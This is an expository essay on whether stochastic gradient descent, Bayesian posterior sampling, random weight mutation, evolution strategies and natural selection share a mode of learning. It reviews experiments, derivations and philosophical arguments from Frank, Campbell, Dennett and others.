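When the training set is small, researchers can sample the posterior directly instead of using a Gaussian process. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, drew weights uniformly at random until a network labelled every training example correctly. This procedure, which they call guess and check, produces exact posterior draws for a finite network with a flat prior over a bounded range. It quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows, because a random labelling matches 16 binary labels on average once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels once in about four billion.

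Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check did about as well on new data as SGD, and so did Pattern Search, which adjusts the weights without gradients. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions that generalise well occupy much more of the weight space than solutions that do not. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that this hypothesis makes similar predictions to the Bayesian sampling hypothesis, because networks usually start from uniform or Gaussian weights.

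Peleg and Hein traced the agreement to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues used for SGD. They trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check reached 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed.

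Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once the network labels the training images correctly. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and SGD stops with some training images still close to the boundary between the two labels. Guess and check is unaffected because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by a positive number does not change which label the network predicts.

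When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, SGD improved almost all of them. So with 16 examples, good solutions occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data, but SGD finds them. Widening the network helped SGD but not guess and check. Adding layers hurt guess and check, and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for small training sets.

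### The amount of training data

The conflict with Mingard and colleagues' results may come from differences in training set size. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied sizes between the two extremes, using binary networks, whose weights take only two values, and an algorithm from physics that estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Across several architectures and data sets, SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

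Mingard and colleagues had seen a similar trend. With 1,000 MNIST images, only about 40% of Adagrad training runs produced functions that they also found by posterior sampling. The overlap was much larger with 5,000 or more images.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one random network in a million has an error rate of 2%, one in a hundred has an error rate of 20%, and the rest never fit the data. The chance of fitting n examples is then 0.98ⁿ for a good network and 0.8ⁿ for a mediocre one. With 16 examples, good networks make up only 0.3% of those that fit, so an optimiser biased towards them has a large advantage over random sampling. With 100 examples, so few mediocre networks fit that good ones make up more than 99.99%, and random sampling does just as well. Similar accuracy on large training sets is therefore weak evidence that SGD samples the posterior, and comparing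 individual functions is a stricter test.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random sampling can generalise in ReLU networks with continuous weights. They consider a network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from those that fit n examples almost exactly. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can represent the true function, the probability of a wrong prediction on new data is at most about

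w × d × W × D / n,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The proof constructs a large volume of big networks that behave almost exactly like the small one. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the expression is 300,000/n, although the big network has about nine million weights.

The theorem explains how the map from weights to functions can favour good solutions without an optimiser, but it does not show that SGD favours solutions in the same way. The bound is also uninformative for 16 examples, where Peleg and Hein found the largest advantage for SGD. Another version of the bound allows for a fraction ε of the training labels being wrong. It is roughly W × ε, so for a network of width 1,000 it gives no guarantee once more than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

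### Long sampling chains and larger models

Another approach samples the posterior of a finite network directly with a long Markov chain. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the weights momentum and uses the gradient to move them long distances between samples. In the limit of an infinitely long chain, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the exact posterior. According to *Looking at the posterior* (2022), researchers have applied such methods to networks as large as a 20-layer ResNet, using intensive computation.

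These chains avoid both the infinite-width approximation and the restriction to tiny training sets. However, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) warns that nobody can be sure a chain has run long enough. A chain that has missed a large region of good solutions can look converged. Counting functions as Mingard and colleagues did would also require very many nearly independent samples, so long chains are better suited to comparing average predictions.

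*From Global to Local* (2025) proposes the more modest goal of testing samplers on the region around one solution, where the correct scaling of volume with loss is known from theory. Such tests can show whether a sampler describes that region accurately, but not how often SGD ends there rather than in another region.

The evidence for larger models is therefore mostly indirect. The main MNIST network of Mingard and colleagues, with about 1.9 million weights, was small enough for them to train a million times. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that poisoned minima, which generalise extremely poorly, had much smaller volumes than the minima that training normally finds. According to the same paper, however, experiments had confirmed the hypothesis's prediction about other optimisers only on small versions of MNIST.

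Large language models also lack the clear stopping point of these experiments. A classifier can label every training example correctly, but a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and several continuations may be reasonable. The likelihood is therefore not just 0 or 1, and the posterior depends on how well each function fits the data as well as on its volume. More training data might bring SGD closer to the posterior, as in the experiments with binary networks, but longer training could also let the optimiser's biases affect the result more.

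## Random mutation of network weights as noisy gradient descent

Guess and check draws each network independently of earlier attempts. A mutation scheme makes a small random change to the current network and keeps the change only if the new network passes a test. When the mutations are small, the weights on average follow gradient descent, although the scheme never computes a gradient.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a single network with loss U. Each step adds an independent Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every weight. The Metropolis rule accepts the mutation with probability min(1, exp(−βΔU)), where ΔU is the change in loss and β is the inverse temperature. If the rule rejects the mutation, the weights return to their previous values. In biology, the probability of fixation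 corresponds to this acceptance probability.

### From mutations to the gradient

Around the current weights, the landscape is nearly a straight slope, so a small mutation ε changes the loss by about ε · ∇U, the sum over all weights of each change times the slope for that weight. The rule accepts every downhill mutation, and it accepts an uphill one with probability of about 1 − βΔU. If it accepted everything, the average movement would be zero, because ε is exactly as likely as −ε. The average movement therefore comes entirely from the uphill mutations that the rule rejects:

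average change in w = −β × E[ε (ε · ∇U), uphill mutations only].

The product ε(ε · ∇U) is the same for ε and −ε, and one of the two is always uphill, so the uphill mutations contribute half of the full average. The full average is σ²∇U, because the weights mutate independently. Hence

average change in w = −(βσ²/2) × ∇U,

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The rule accepts nearly all tiny mutations, so the random part of each step has a variance of about σ² per weight. At β = 1, both parts match the Langevin update with a step size of σ². Physicists had found the same correspondence for moving particles in the 1990s.

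The formula holds only when βΔU is well below 1. On a constant slope of 5 with β = 1, the exact average step is shorter than the formula gives, by 4% at σ = 0.01 and by 30% at σ = 0.1.

At zero temperature, where β is infinite, the rule accepts a mutation only if the loss does not rise, and the formula fails. Measured along the gradient, a mutation is a single Gaussian number, and the rule keeps only the downhill half of its distribution. If rejected mutations count as zero, the mean is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. In every other direction, the accepted mutations still cancel on average. The result is

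average change in w = −(σ/√(2π)) × ∇U/|∇U|,

where |∇U| is the length of the gradient. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction, so the network descends as fast on a gentle slope as on a steep one. This is normalised gradient descent. The noise has a variance of σ²/2 per weight, because the rule rejects half of the mutations.

### Tests on small networks

Whitelam and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a sine wave. The first network had one hidden layer of 30 units and 90 weights, and they trained it using strict acceptance and mutations with σ = 0.0000025. Ten such mutations correspond to one step of normalised gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.00001. In single runs, each weight fluctuated around its path under gradient descent. The average over 1,000 runs followed that path closely, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. In a network with eight hidden layers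 and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs was essentially the network that gradient descent produced. With mutations a thousand times larger, the results no longer matched gradient descent.

A third test used the Metropolis rule with β = 1000 and σ = 0.00045 on a layer of 256 units. Single runs looked little like gradient descent, and only the average of 1,000 runs matched it. This is unsurprising at such a high temperature. The loss was the mean squared error over 1,000 points, so β = 1000 corresponds to a posterior for measurements with a noise variance of 1/2, which equals the variance of the sine wave.

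Smaller mutations would not have made those single runs smoother, because at a finite β the gradient term and the variance of the noise both shrink as σ², so their ratio stays the same. Under strict acceptance, the total noise over a given distance does shrink with σ. The average over runs follows gradient descent only while the runs stay close together. If half of them end in one valley and half in another, the averaged weights lie in between, possibly on the ridge.

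### The stationary distribution

At finite β, the scheme's stationary distribution is proportional to exp(−βU). If U is the posterior energy and β is 1, this distribution is the posterior. Unlike the match with gradient descent, this result holds for mutations of any size, because the Metropolis rule satisfies detailed balance exactly. In the one-weight example, the long-run variance is 0.2 for every σ, whereas the Langevin update gave 0.2025. Very large mutations only slow the sampler, because the rule rejects most of them.

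The sine-wave tests do not illustrate this result. Their loss has no regulariser, so a hidden unit whose output weight is near zero can have input weights of any size with almost no effect on the loss. The integral of exp(−βU) is therefore infinite, and the runs had no stationary distribution. Under strict acceptance, the problem is instead that the loss can never rise, so the network may get stuck in a local minimum.

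### The cost of blind mutation

The more weights a network has, the less of each mutation points along the gradient. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) gives a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a given angle of the gradient. For 60 degrees, the chance is 1 in 17 with ten weights and 1 in 20 million with a hundred. This hardly matters on a straight slope, because half of all mutations go downhill however many weights there are. On a curved landscape, the sideways part of a mutation raises the loss on average by σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all directions, where σ is the standard deviation of the change to each weight. To keep this increase below the downhill gain, σ has to shrink as the number of curved directions grows. If all d weights matter equally, σ must shrink as 1/d, and training takes on the order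 of d times as many steps as gradient descent. If only a hundred directions are curved, the factor is around a hundred, even in a network with a billion weights.

Experiments suggest that networks are closer to the favourable case. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2022), in *Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant*, measured how often strict acceptance kept a mutation of fixed size. At a given loss, the rate fell only about tenfold as the network grew from about a hundred weights to about a million. It fell much more sharply as the loss decreased, so the last improvements took the most attempted mutations.

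On MNIST digits, a network with 13,002 weights reached about 95% accuracy by mutation and 96% by gradient descent after 100,000 passes through the data. For ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, both methods reached about 99.2%, but gradient descent was faster. The mutation method in that comparison was adaptive, favouring directions that had recently worked and making smaller mutations after repeated failures.

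The adaptive method also trained some networks that gradient descent could not. For example, it trained a simple recurrent network to tell zeros from ones with 99.8% accuracy while reading each image one pixel at a time. Gradient descent and Adam both failed on this task because the gradient was close to zero over much of the landscape. Mutations keep moving the weights at random across flat regions until they reach a slope, which a scheme that only imitated gradient descent would not do.

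### An argument about natural selection

A 2022 online essay applies similar reasoning to natural selection. It assumes that a fixed function f scores every genome, that genomes consist of a fixed number of continuous quantities, and that mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction. In the simplest version, a parent splits into an exact copy and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The mutant's chance of becoming the next parent can depend in any way on the difference in f between the two, as long as a higher score for the mutant never lowers that chance.

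The proof relies on symmetry. For tiny mutations, the difference in f depends only on the mutation's component along the gradient. Two mutations with the same component along the gradient and opposite sideways components are equally common and equally successful, so the sideways components cancel and selection climbs the gradient of f in expectation. A single successful mutation may still point almost anywhere in the uphill half of the space, or even slightly downhill.

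The same proof covers a larger population if each mutation either disappears or reaches fixation before the next one arises, as in the Sella–Hirsh model. The essay also sketches a version in which many mutations spread at once and recombination mixes the genomes so thoroughly that each mutation succeeds or fails independently of the others. This version works only if the population never splits into separate species and mutations do not alter one another's effects. The assumption that mutations are vanishingly small ensures the second condition.

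The author stressed that none of these assumptions is wholly true of real organisms. If some mutations are more common than others, selection follows a biased version of the gradient. If fitness depends on the rest of the population, a mutation may settle at an intermediate frequency instead of disappearing or reaching fixation. The author compared that case to training methods in which a program plays against copies of itself, rather than to ordinary SGD.

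### Objections and replies

The essay called its result a mathematical equivalence between natural selection and SGD. A critic in the comments objected that SGD is more than gradient descent with noise, because its noise comes from mini-batches and depends on the data. Suppose two weights have an average gradient of zero, but each training example pushes either both up or both down. SGD then always moves the two weights together, whereas symmetric mutations move them independently because neither weight affects the chance of success.

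The critic's second objection was that the step in the essay's model depends on the size of the gradient in an unspecified way, whereas SGD multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that does not depend on the gradient's size. Calling the two equivalent would require knowing when the model's learning rate is constant. The correspondence for networks partly answers this. Metropolis acceptance at a finite β gives a constant rate of βσ²/2, but strict acceptance does not give a constant rate, because its steps have the same average length whatever the size of the gradient. More generally, the rate is constant for small enough mutations if the chance of success varies smoothly with the difference in f and is above zero when there is no difference.

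The third objection was about the proof's significance. If mutations are symmetric and too small for curvature to matter, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step must follow it. By this standard, almost every local search that does not calculate second derivatives would count as gradient descent. The critic pointed out that the differences between such methods matter in practice, since Adam is often much faster than SGD and finds different solutions. SGD also works well with large steps, which the proof does not cover.

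In reply, the author conceded that the essay had not shown the noise to be equivalent, but considered this a minor detail. A model with varying environments could also produce correlated steps, as varying mini-batches do. On step size, the author noted that momentum, RMSProp and Adam also change the steps of plain SGD, and doubted that such differences would affect the conclusions people want to draw from the analogy.

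In a later review of the essay, the author made the narrower claim that the models take noisy gradient steps when mutations are small, which places them in the broad class of stochastic gradient methods. The author acknowledged that calling this class "SGD" without qualification could mislead, and described all the models as still far from real natural selection. The models leave out the formation of species, changing fitness landscapes and learning within a lifetime.

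The narrower claim is sound, but the noise affects where the process ends up. In the model with the product uw, symmetric mutations under the Metropolis rule would not collapse the weights onto a line as SGD does. With a regulariser, the distribution of the weights would converge to the posterior. In this respect, a mutating network is a better Bayesian sampler than one trained by SGD. The symmetry objection also limits what we can learn about biology from the proof, because the same result would hold for any blind local search.

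Kucharavy and colleagues reproduce the mini-batch noise as well. Their algorithm tries many small random steps, or mutants, from the current weights, scores them on one mini-batch and takes the best. They prove that, as the number of mutants grows without limit and the steps become tiny, the chosen step converges to SGD's step for that mini-batch, provided the two steps have the same length. But the chance of a random step landing near the gradient falls so quickly with the number of weights that no feasible number of mutants would come close to this limit in a large network.

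### Natural gradient descent and the replicator equation

These arguments follow a single network or genome. *Conjugate Natural Selection* (Raab, de Alfaro and Liu, 2022) instead starts from the replicator equation for a whole population. If ρ(h) is the share of hypothesis h and its fitness is minus its loss L(h), then log ρ(h) changes at the rate L̄ − L(h), where L̄ is the average loss. When h stands for all the weights of a network, there are too many possible values of h to track every share. A practical alternative is to restrict ρ to a family of distributions with a few parameters θ, such as the Gaussians. Selection usually pushes the distribution out of the family, for instance by giving it two peaks, so we need to find the change in θ that best approximates the effect of selection.

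Raab and colleagues measure the mismatch by

error = ½ × E[(d log ρ(h)/dt − (L̄ − L(h)))²],

where E is the average over the population. The minimum is at

dθ/dt = −F⁻¹ × ∇L̄,

which is natural gradient descent. F is the Fisher information matrix, the covariance of the slopes of log ρ(h) with respect to the parameters. It measures how much a small change in θ alters the distribution. The proof is short. Differentiating the error with respect to dθ/dt gives F × dθ/dt + ∇L̄, which is zero for natural gradient descent. The second derivative is F, which is never negative in any direction, so this is a minimum.

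For a Gaussian population with mean m and variance v, the rule for the mean is

dm/dt = −v × (slope of L̄ with respect to m).

The mean moves faster when the population is more varied, and it stops when the variation is gone. In the one-weight example, if the population starts as the prior and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, natural gradient descent takes the population exactly to the posterior at time 1. The match is exact because selection on a quadratic loss keeps a Gaussian population Gaussian.

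Researchers had already shown that the replicator equation is natural gradient descent when each type's share of the population is a separate parameter. Raab and colleagues extend the result to any family of distributions that varies smoothly enough with its parameters, and they prove a matching result for Bayesian inference. However, the fit is best only at each moment, and small errors can add up to a very different outcome. A Gaussian cannot represent a population that selection would split between two distant peaks. Raab and colleagues therefore warn that the family has to suit the problem.

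The theorem also does not describe ordinary network training, because the parameters θ describe a population of networks, while SGD adjusts the weights of one. A general Gaussian over a million weights has about 500 billion parameters. The paper's demonstrations are much smaller. One minimises a function of two variables with many local minima, using 40 sampled points per step.

### Evolution strategies in language models

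Evolution strategies are algorithms that sample random variations of a solution, usually from a Gaussian, and use their scores to choose where to sample next. Some also adapt the width and shape of the Gaussian, but the version in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) keeps the width fixed and moves only the mean. At each step, it makes many randomly perturbed copies of a language model and scores them on a task. It then averages the perturbations, counting those with above-average scores positively and those with below-average scores negatively, and adds the result to the model's weights. The expected update again points along a gradient, that of the copies' average score, even though the method doesn't accept or reject individual copies.

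Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared this method with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that computes gradients. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. With 300 steps per task, the evolution strategy scored 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points higher than GRPO on all four. Yet when they trained a model on the tasks one after another, with 100 steps each, the evolution strategy moved the weights about 90 to 110 times as far from the original model as GRPO did, and in an almost perpendicular direction. Models with weights on the straight line between the two solutions performed about as well as the solutions themselves.

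Nearly all of the extra distance comes from random movement in directions that hardly affect the task. If every direction were flat, the expected squared distance after T steps would be

α² × T × d / M,

where α is the step size, d the number of weights and M the number of perturbed copies. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and M = 30, the distance is about 87, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 after the first task. Under their theory for a straight slope, less than one part in 100 million of the squared movement in each step is along the gradient. As with genetic drift, the random part shrinks as the population grows.

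Directions that are flat for one task can still matter for another. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports more forgetting with an evolution strategy than with GRPO, in smaller models, and attributes it to larger changes to more of the weights.

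## Does a shared form show a shared mode of learning?

A mode of learning is the mechanism by which a system produces variants, tests them and keeps what works, so two systems can follow the same equation without sharing a mode of learning. Even the equations in the seven results describe quite different things. In the table, a temperature of 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule.

| Result | Distribution over | What carries it | Prior | Likelihood | Temperature | Exact? |
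|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | types | members of one population | shares before selection | fitness | 1 for one generation, 1/t for t generations of constant fitness | yes, in an infinite population |
| Selection with mutation | types, as states of a changing environment | members of one population | shares after the last round of mutation | fitness | 1 | yes, in an infinite population whose mutation probabilities match the environment's changes |
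| Rare mutations in a finite population | genotypes | one population over time, or many isolated ones | neutral distribution | fitness | 1/ν, about 1/(2N_e) | in the limit of very rare, reversible mutations, at equilibrium |
| SGD near a minimum | weights in one valley | one training run over time | regulariser | exponential of minus the summed loss | ηnC/(2B) | only if the noise is constant and has the right shape |
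| SGD with uneven noise | weights | one training run over time | flat | exponential of minus Φ, which usually differs from the loss | η/(2B) | not for the true posterior |
| Functions that training finds | labellings of a test set | many training runs | share of random networks with that labelling | 1 if the network fits the training data, 0 if not | none | no, but the leading functions typically agree within a factor of ten |
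| Random mutation of weights | weights | one network over time | regulariser, if any | exponential of minus the summed loss | 1/β | yes under the Metropolis rule, if an equilibrium exists |

Bayes' rule describes how each generation turns a prior into a posterior under selection, with or without mutation. For rare mutations, SGD and mutated weights, it instead describes where a process settles, and for the functions that training finds, it describes where many separate runs stop.

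### Selection is Bayesian, SGD is Bayesian

The word "Bayesian" means different things when applied to selection and to SGD, so calling both Bayesian does not show that they are the same process. The claim that selection is Bayesian usually rests on the replicator equation, and the claim that SGD is Bayesian on the work of Mandt and colleagues.

Suppose the weights in a large population of one-weight models follow the posterior from the earlier example, with mean 2.4 and variance 0.2. A fifth measurement, with a value of 6, changes the posterior's mean to 3 and its variance to 1/6. If each model leaves offspring in proportion to the likelihood of the new measurement under its weight, the population's weights follow the new posterior after one generation, although no model has changed its weight.

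A Langevin sampler holds one value of the weight at a time, which might be 2.1 when the measurement arrives. The measurement changes the slope at that value, and at a step size of 0.01 the sampler needs about 23 steps to cover half the distance to 3 on average. Even after it settles, it holds a single number, such as 3.3. The posterior appears only in a long record of its values or across many samplers. Ordinary SGD with a falling learning rate leaves no such record because it ends close to the minimum.

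The same ambiguity exists within evolutionary theory. In the earlier example, genotype b is 0.1% fitter than genotype a. If a very large population starts with equal shares of each, the replicator equation predicts that b will reach 88% after 1,998 generations. For a Wright–Fisher population with an effective size of 1,000 and very rare mutations, the Sella–Hirsh formula also gives 88% for b, because its exponent ν is also 1,998. In the very large population, 88% is the share of individuals with b at that moment, and it is still rising toward 100%. The 88% in the small population is the share of time that the whole population spends at b, which stays constant.

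A better version of the argument would compare the Sella–Hirsh population with SGD near a minimum. Each is a single trajectory that can settle into a tempered posterior, and a small batch does act somewhat like a small population. However, a shared stationary distribution does not make two processes the same, since Langevin dynamics, the Metropolis algorithm and Gibbs sampling can all settle into one distribution while moving through the landscape in quite different ways.

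### Campbell's case that selection is inference

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, judged that the Bayesian analogy offered "little more than a match of labels", and that biologists had learned nothing significant about selection from calling the old population a prior and the new one a posterior. Frank left open whether someone might develop the analogy further, but preferred to describe selection in terms of information. Selection raises average log fitness by exactly the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the old and new populations, one in each direction. For types A, B and C in their first generation, the divergences are 0.059 and 0.066, so average log fitness rises by 0.125. Frank interprets this as information that the population gains about its environment.

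In *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, Campbell (2016) replies that Frank had supplied the Bayesian framework without recognising it. Information is always relative to a model that assigns probabilities, so Campbell argues that Frank's measure already assumes a model that learns from evidence.

Campbell's main argument is that natural selection is Bayesian inference because its equation is a Bayesian update, and any process that involves such an update is Bayesian inference. Campbell thinks researchers resist this conclusion because they reserve the term "inference" for people. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, for example, wrote that the purpose of probability theory was to describe human inferences. Campbell would extend the term to non-human agents. A genome then counts as a model in which rival gene variants are the hypotheses and the number of copies of each that reach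 the next generation is the evidence.

Campbell also describes a box of beads that Francis Galton used in 1877 to demonstrate natural selection. The beads in the top compartment represented the parents' traits. As they fell, a divider shaped like the fitness curve removed some of them, and the rest collected at the bottom. Statisticians now use the same device to teach Bayes' theorem.

Dropping the restriction to humans seems reasonable, since a spam filter can draw inferences without having beliefs in the human sense. The definition is the weaker premise, because many things involve a Bayesian update.

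### Two isotopes

Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of atoms of two radioactive isotopes, one with a half-life of one hour and the other two hours. After two hours, a quarter of the first kind and half of the second remain, so 1/3 of the surviving atoms are the first isotope and 2/3 are the second.

This is an exact Bayesian update. The prior is 1/2 for each isotope, and the likelihoods are the probabilities of surviving for two hours, 1/4 and 1/2. A physicist would do the same calculation to infer the isotope of an atom picked from the survivors, but nobody would say that the sample had learned anything.

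By Campbell's short argument, the sample performs Bayesian inference. Campbell could accept this, and does extend the idea as far as quantum physics. Alternatively, Campbell could appeal to a fuller definition later in the paper, where inference uses Bayes' theorem to accumulate knowledge based on evidence. The update alone would then not count as inference, and we would need a separate test of whether the sample accumulates knowledge.

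Campbell's proposed test does not exclude the isotopes. Campbell defines a model's knowledge as 2^(−S), where S is the entropy in bits, so a model with 64 equally likely hypotheses has 6 bits of entropy and a knowledge of 1/64. The isotope sample starts with 1 bit of entropy and a knowledge of 0.50, which rises to 0.53 after two hours and 0.87 after ten.

Strangely, the measure can also fall after a correct update on good evidence. With the drawer of nine fair coins and one bent coin, three heads make the bent coin a serious possibility, so the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.90 bits and Campbell's "knowledge" falls from 0.72 to 0.54.

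Frank's measure of information also fails with the isotopes. Their average log survival rises by 0.116, which is again the sum of the two divergences. This rise cannot be information about an environment, because the decay rates hardly depend on the surroundings.

Unlike these atoms, organisms copy themselves. A trait that helps its bearer reappears in new individuals, some of which have further mutations, so improvements can build on one another. The replicator equation includes neither copying nor mutation, and it treats a type that dies more slowly the same as one that breeds faster. It therefore describes what evolution shares with radioactive decay, but not the copying and new variants that evolution also needs to build eyes and wings.

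The form is not even specific to changes in belief. *Bio-inspired feedback-circuit implementation of discrete, free energy optimizing, winner-take-all computations* gives one update for both inference and decision-making:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(α × ΔW).

If ΔW is the log-likelihood of new data and α is 1, the equation is Bayes' rule. If ΔW is the gain from an action, the equation describes a decision-maker with limited capacity to process information. At α = 1, someone who starts out indifferent between two actions, the second worth ln 2 more than the first, ends up choosing them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. These are the same numbers as in the isotope example, but here they describe a preference.

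### The Price equation as a common language

By 2025, Frank was arguing for a much broader unification. It starts from the Price equation, the identity that Iacovacci also used for mutations as natural experiments. For a trait θ, with fitness w scaled so that its average is 1, the equation is

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E[w × Δθ],

where Δθ is the difference in the trait between parents and their offspring. The covariance equals the variance of θ times the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against θ. Selection therefore moves the average by variance times slope.

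Suppose types A, B and C are wolves that run at 10, 12 and 8 metres per second. Their starting shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so their average speed is 10.2 and its variance is 1.96. Each extra metre per second adds 0.238 to relative fitness. Selection should therefore raise the average by 1.96 × 0.238 = 0.467, to 10.667, which matches the average calculated from the shares after one generation.

This is also the form of a gradient step, with the variance in place of the learning rate. Frank writes the general case as

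Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here f is a force, usually the slope of performance, and M is a metric, which rescales the step in each direction. The bias b covers changes that the slope doesn't cause, and ξ is noise. In plain SGD, M is the learning rate, f is the downhill slope of the loss and ξ comes from the mini-batches. In Newton's method, M is the inverse curvature. The optimiser Adam adjusts M from past gradients and adds momentum as a bias.

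The notation shows some real parallels. Frank classes weight decay as a bias, and mutation has the same place in the Price equation. In the Sella–Hirsh model, mutation also determines the prior (the neutral distribution), as weight decay does in training. The derivation also helps explain why Fisher information appears in both fields. Fisher information measures the size of a change in the shares, and among all changes of a given size, selection makes the one that improves average performance most.

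The difficulty is in going from a population to a single network. Frank argues that M, f, b and ξ are all we need to calculate the change in the average, so it doesn't matter whether they come from a population or from somewhere else. That is true of the calculation, but the mechanism also depends on where M comes from, which the formula leaves open. In the wolves, M comes from variation in speed, and selection uses that variation up. Their variance falls from 1.96 to 1.65 in the first generation, and if every wolf ran at the same speed, M would be zero and selection would stop. SGD works with a single network because an engineer has set M to some positive number.

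Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change" and says it is not an empirical hypothesis. No observation could contradict it. Even if a fault set all of a network's weights to zero, the formula would still hold, with the whole change assigned to the bias term. The law can help people compare two processes, but because every change fits it, the fact that both processes fit it is not evidence that they are alike.

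### What is computed and how

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, and why, from the procedure it uses and from the hardware that carries out the procedure. Two people can compute the same thing, such as the number of dots in a grid of 20 rows and 30 columns, by different procedures if one counts the dots and the other multiplies. The difference shows when the grid doubles in size, because counting then takes twice as long and multiplying hardly any longer.

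Czégel and colleagues use a similar distinction in *Bayes and Darwin*, where they discuss the analogies between learning and evolution, and the limits of those analogies, at a "computational" and an "algorithmic-mechanical" level. The equality of the replicator equation and Bayes' rule belongs to the computational level, because it relates inputs to outputs and would hold for any mechanism that produced the same shares. A Wright–Fisher population and a particle filter match more closely, because they also follow the same steps.

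Nobody has found a match of this kind between a population and ordinary SGD. The closest candidate is the random mutation of network weights, but it matches gradient descent only on average, and the average doesn't show the mutations that were rejected. SGD calculates each step and takes it, without generating alternatives to reject.

Even at the computational level, the agreement depends on the settings. In a constant environment, a large population ends up at the fittest type, and SGD with learning-rate decay ends up near a minimum. Both are optimisers at that level of description, but the description also fits processes that don't learn, such as water running downhill.

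### Trial and error, and learning without it

*Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes how the philosopher Daniel Dennett sorts creatures by how they generate and test solutions. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also adapt during their lives, by trying actions and repeating those that bring rewards. Popperian creatures test actions internally and carry out only the promising ones. Dennett argues that every adaptive improvement must ultimately depend on a process of generating and testing. If he is right, SGD must either be such a process or depend on one.

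Godfrey-Smith adds Humean creatures, which learn that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food without trying anything out. This ability is widespread. Spiders, wasps and the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can all learn this way, although a review of invertebrate learning listed no reports of trial-and-error learning in any of the three. According to the review, all the animals known to learn by trial and error can also learn by association.

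Training on labelled examples is closest to Humean learning. The network learns which answers go with which inputs, and it is shown the correct answer whatever it outputs. Reinforcement learning is Skinnerian, because the network has to produce an answer before it can receive a reward. A program that plays through possible moves before choosing one is Popperian. All of these can use SGD to change their weights, so SGD is a means of adjustment available to several of Dennett's types rather than a type itself.

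The boundaries are not sharp. Godfrey-Smith reports that some specialists doubt experiments can cleanly separate association from trial and error, because an animal may only be learning that the experience of pressing a lever predicts food. Dennett (2018) describes the scheme's aim as marking plateaus while still allowing for gradual change, so borderline cases are not a serious objection.

A defender of Dennett could say that natural selection produced the Humean creatures' brains, and that engineers arrived at SGD by trying many methods and keeping the ones that worked. Both claims may well be true, but then SGD is a product of selection rather than an instance of it.

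We can't infer whether a mechanism operates in one system from whether it operates in another, even if the same equations describe both. *What Darwin Got Wrong* calls natural selection and B. F. Skinner's theory of learning "virtually identical", and asks why the objections that defeated Skinner's theory don't also defeat Darwin's. But trial and error can explain how finches acquired their beaks even if it doesn't explain how people learn language.

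### Variation, direction and credit

*Novelty and imitation within the brain* lists what any Darwinian process needs: replicating units, hereditary variation and selection. The units can be made of anything, so neural networks could qualify in principle. A population of networks clearly qualifies if the best performers are copied with small changes. Ordinary SGD has only one set of weights, so it has no replicating units and no variation among them.

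Bayesian sampling is not enough to make a process Darwinian. Csillag and colleagues class the two-unit collectives at the start of their simulations as non-Darwinian because they lack heredity and their results do not accumulate.

SGD also calculates the direction of each change from the training examples, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help. Even where mutations follow the gradient on average, the failed ones make the search less efficient, and this loss of efficiency grows with the number of weights that affect performance.

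Natural selection and stochastic gradient descent also assign credit to individual parts differently. Suppose one gene variant raises fitness by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.1. In one population, half of the individuals have both variants and half have neither, so carriers have a fitness of 1.1 and the rest have a fitness of 1. Both variants then rise from 50% to 52.4%, and the harmful one spreads because it always occurs with the useful one. In another population, all four combinations are equally common, so the useful variant rises from 50% to 54.8% and the harmful one falls to 47.6%.

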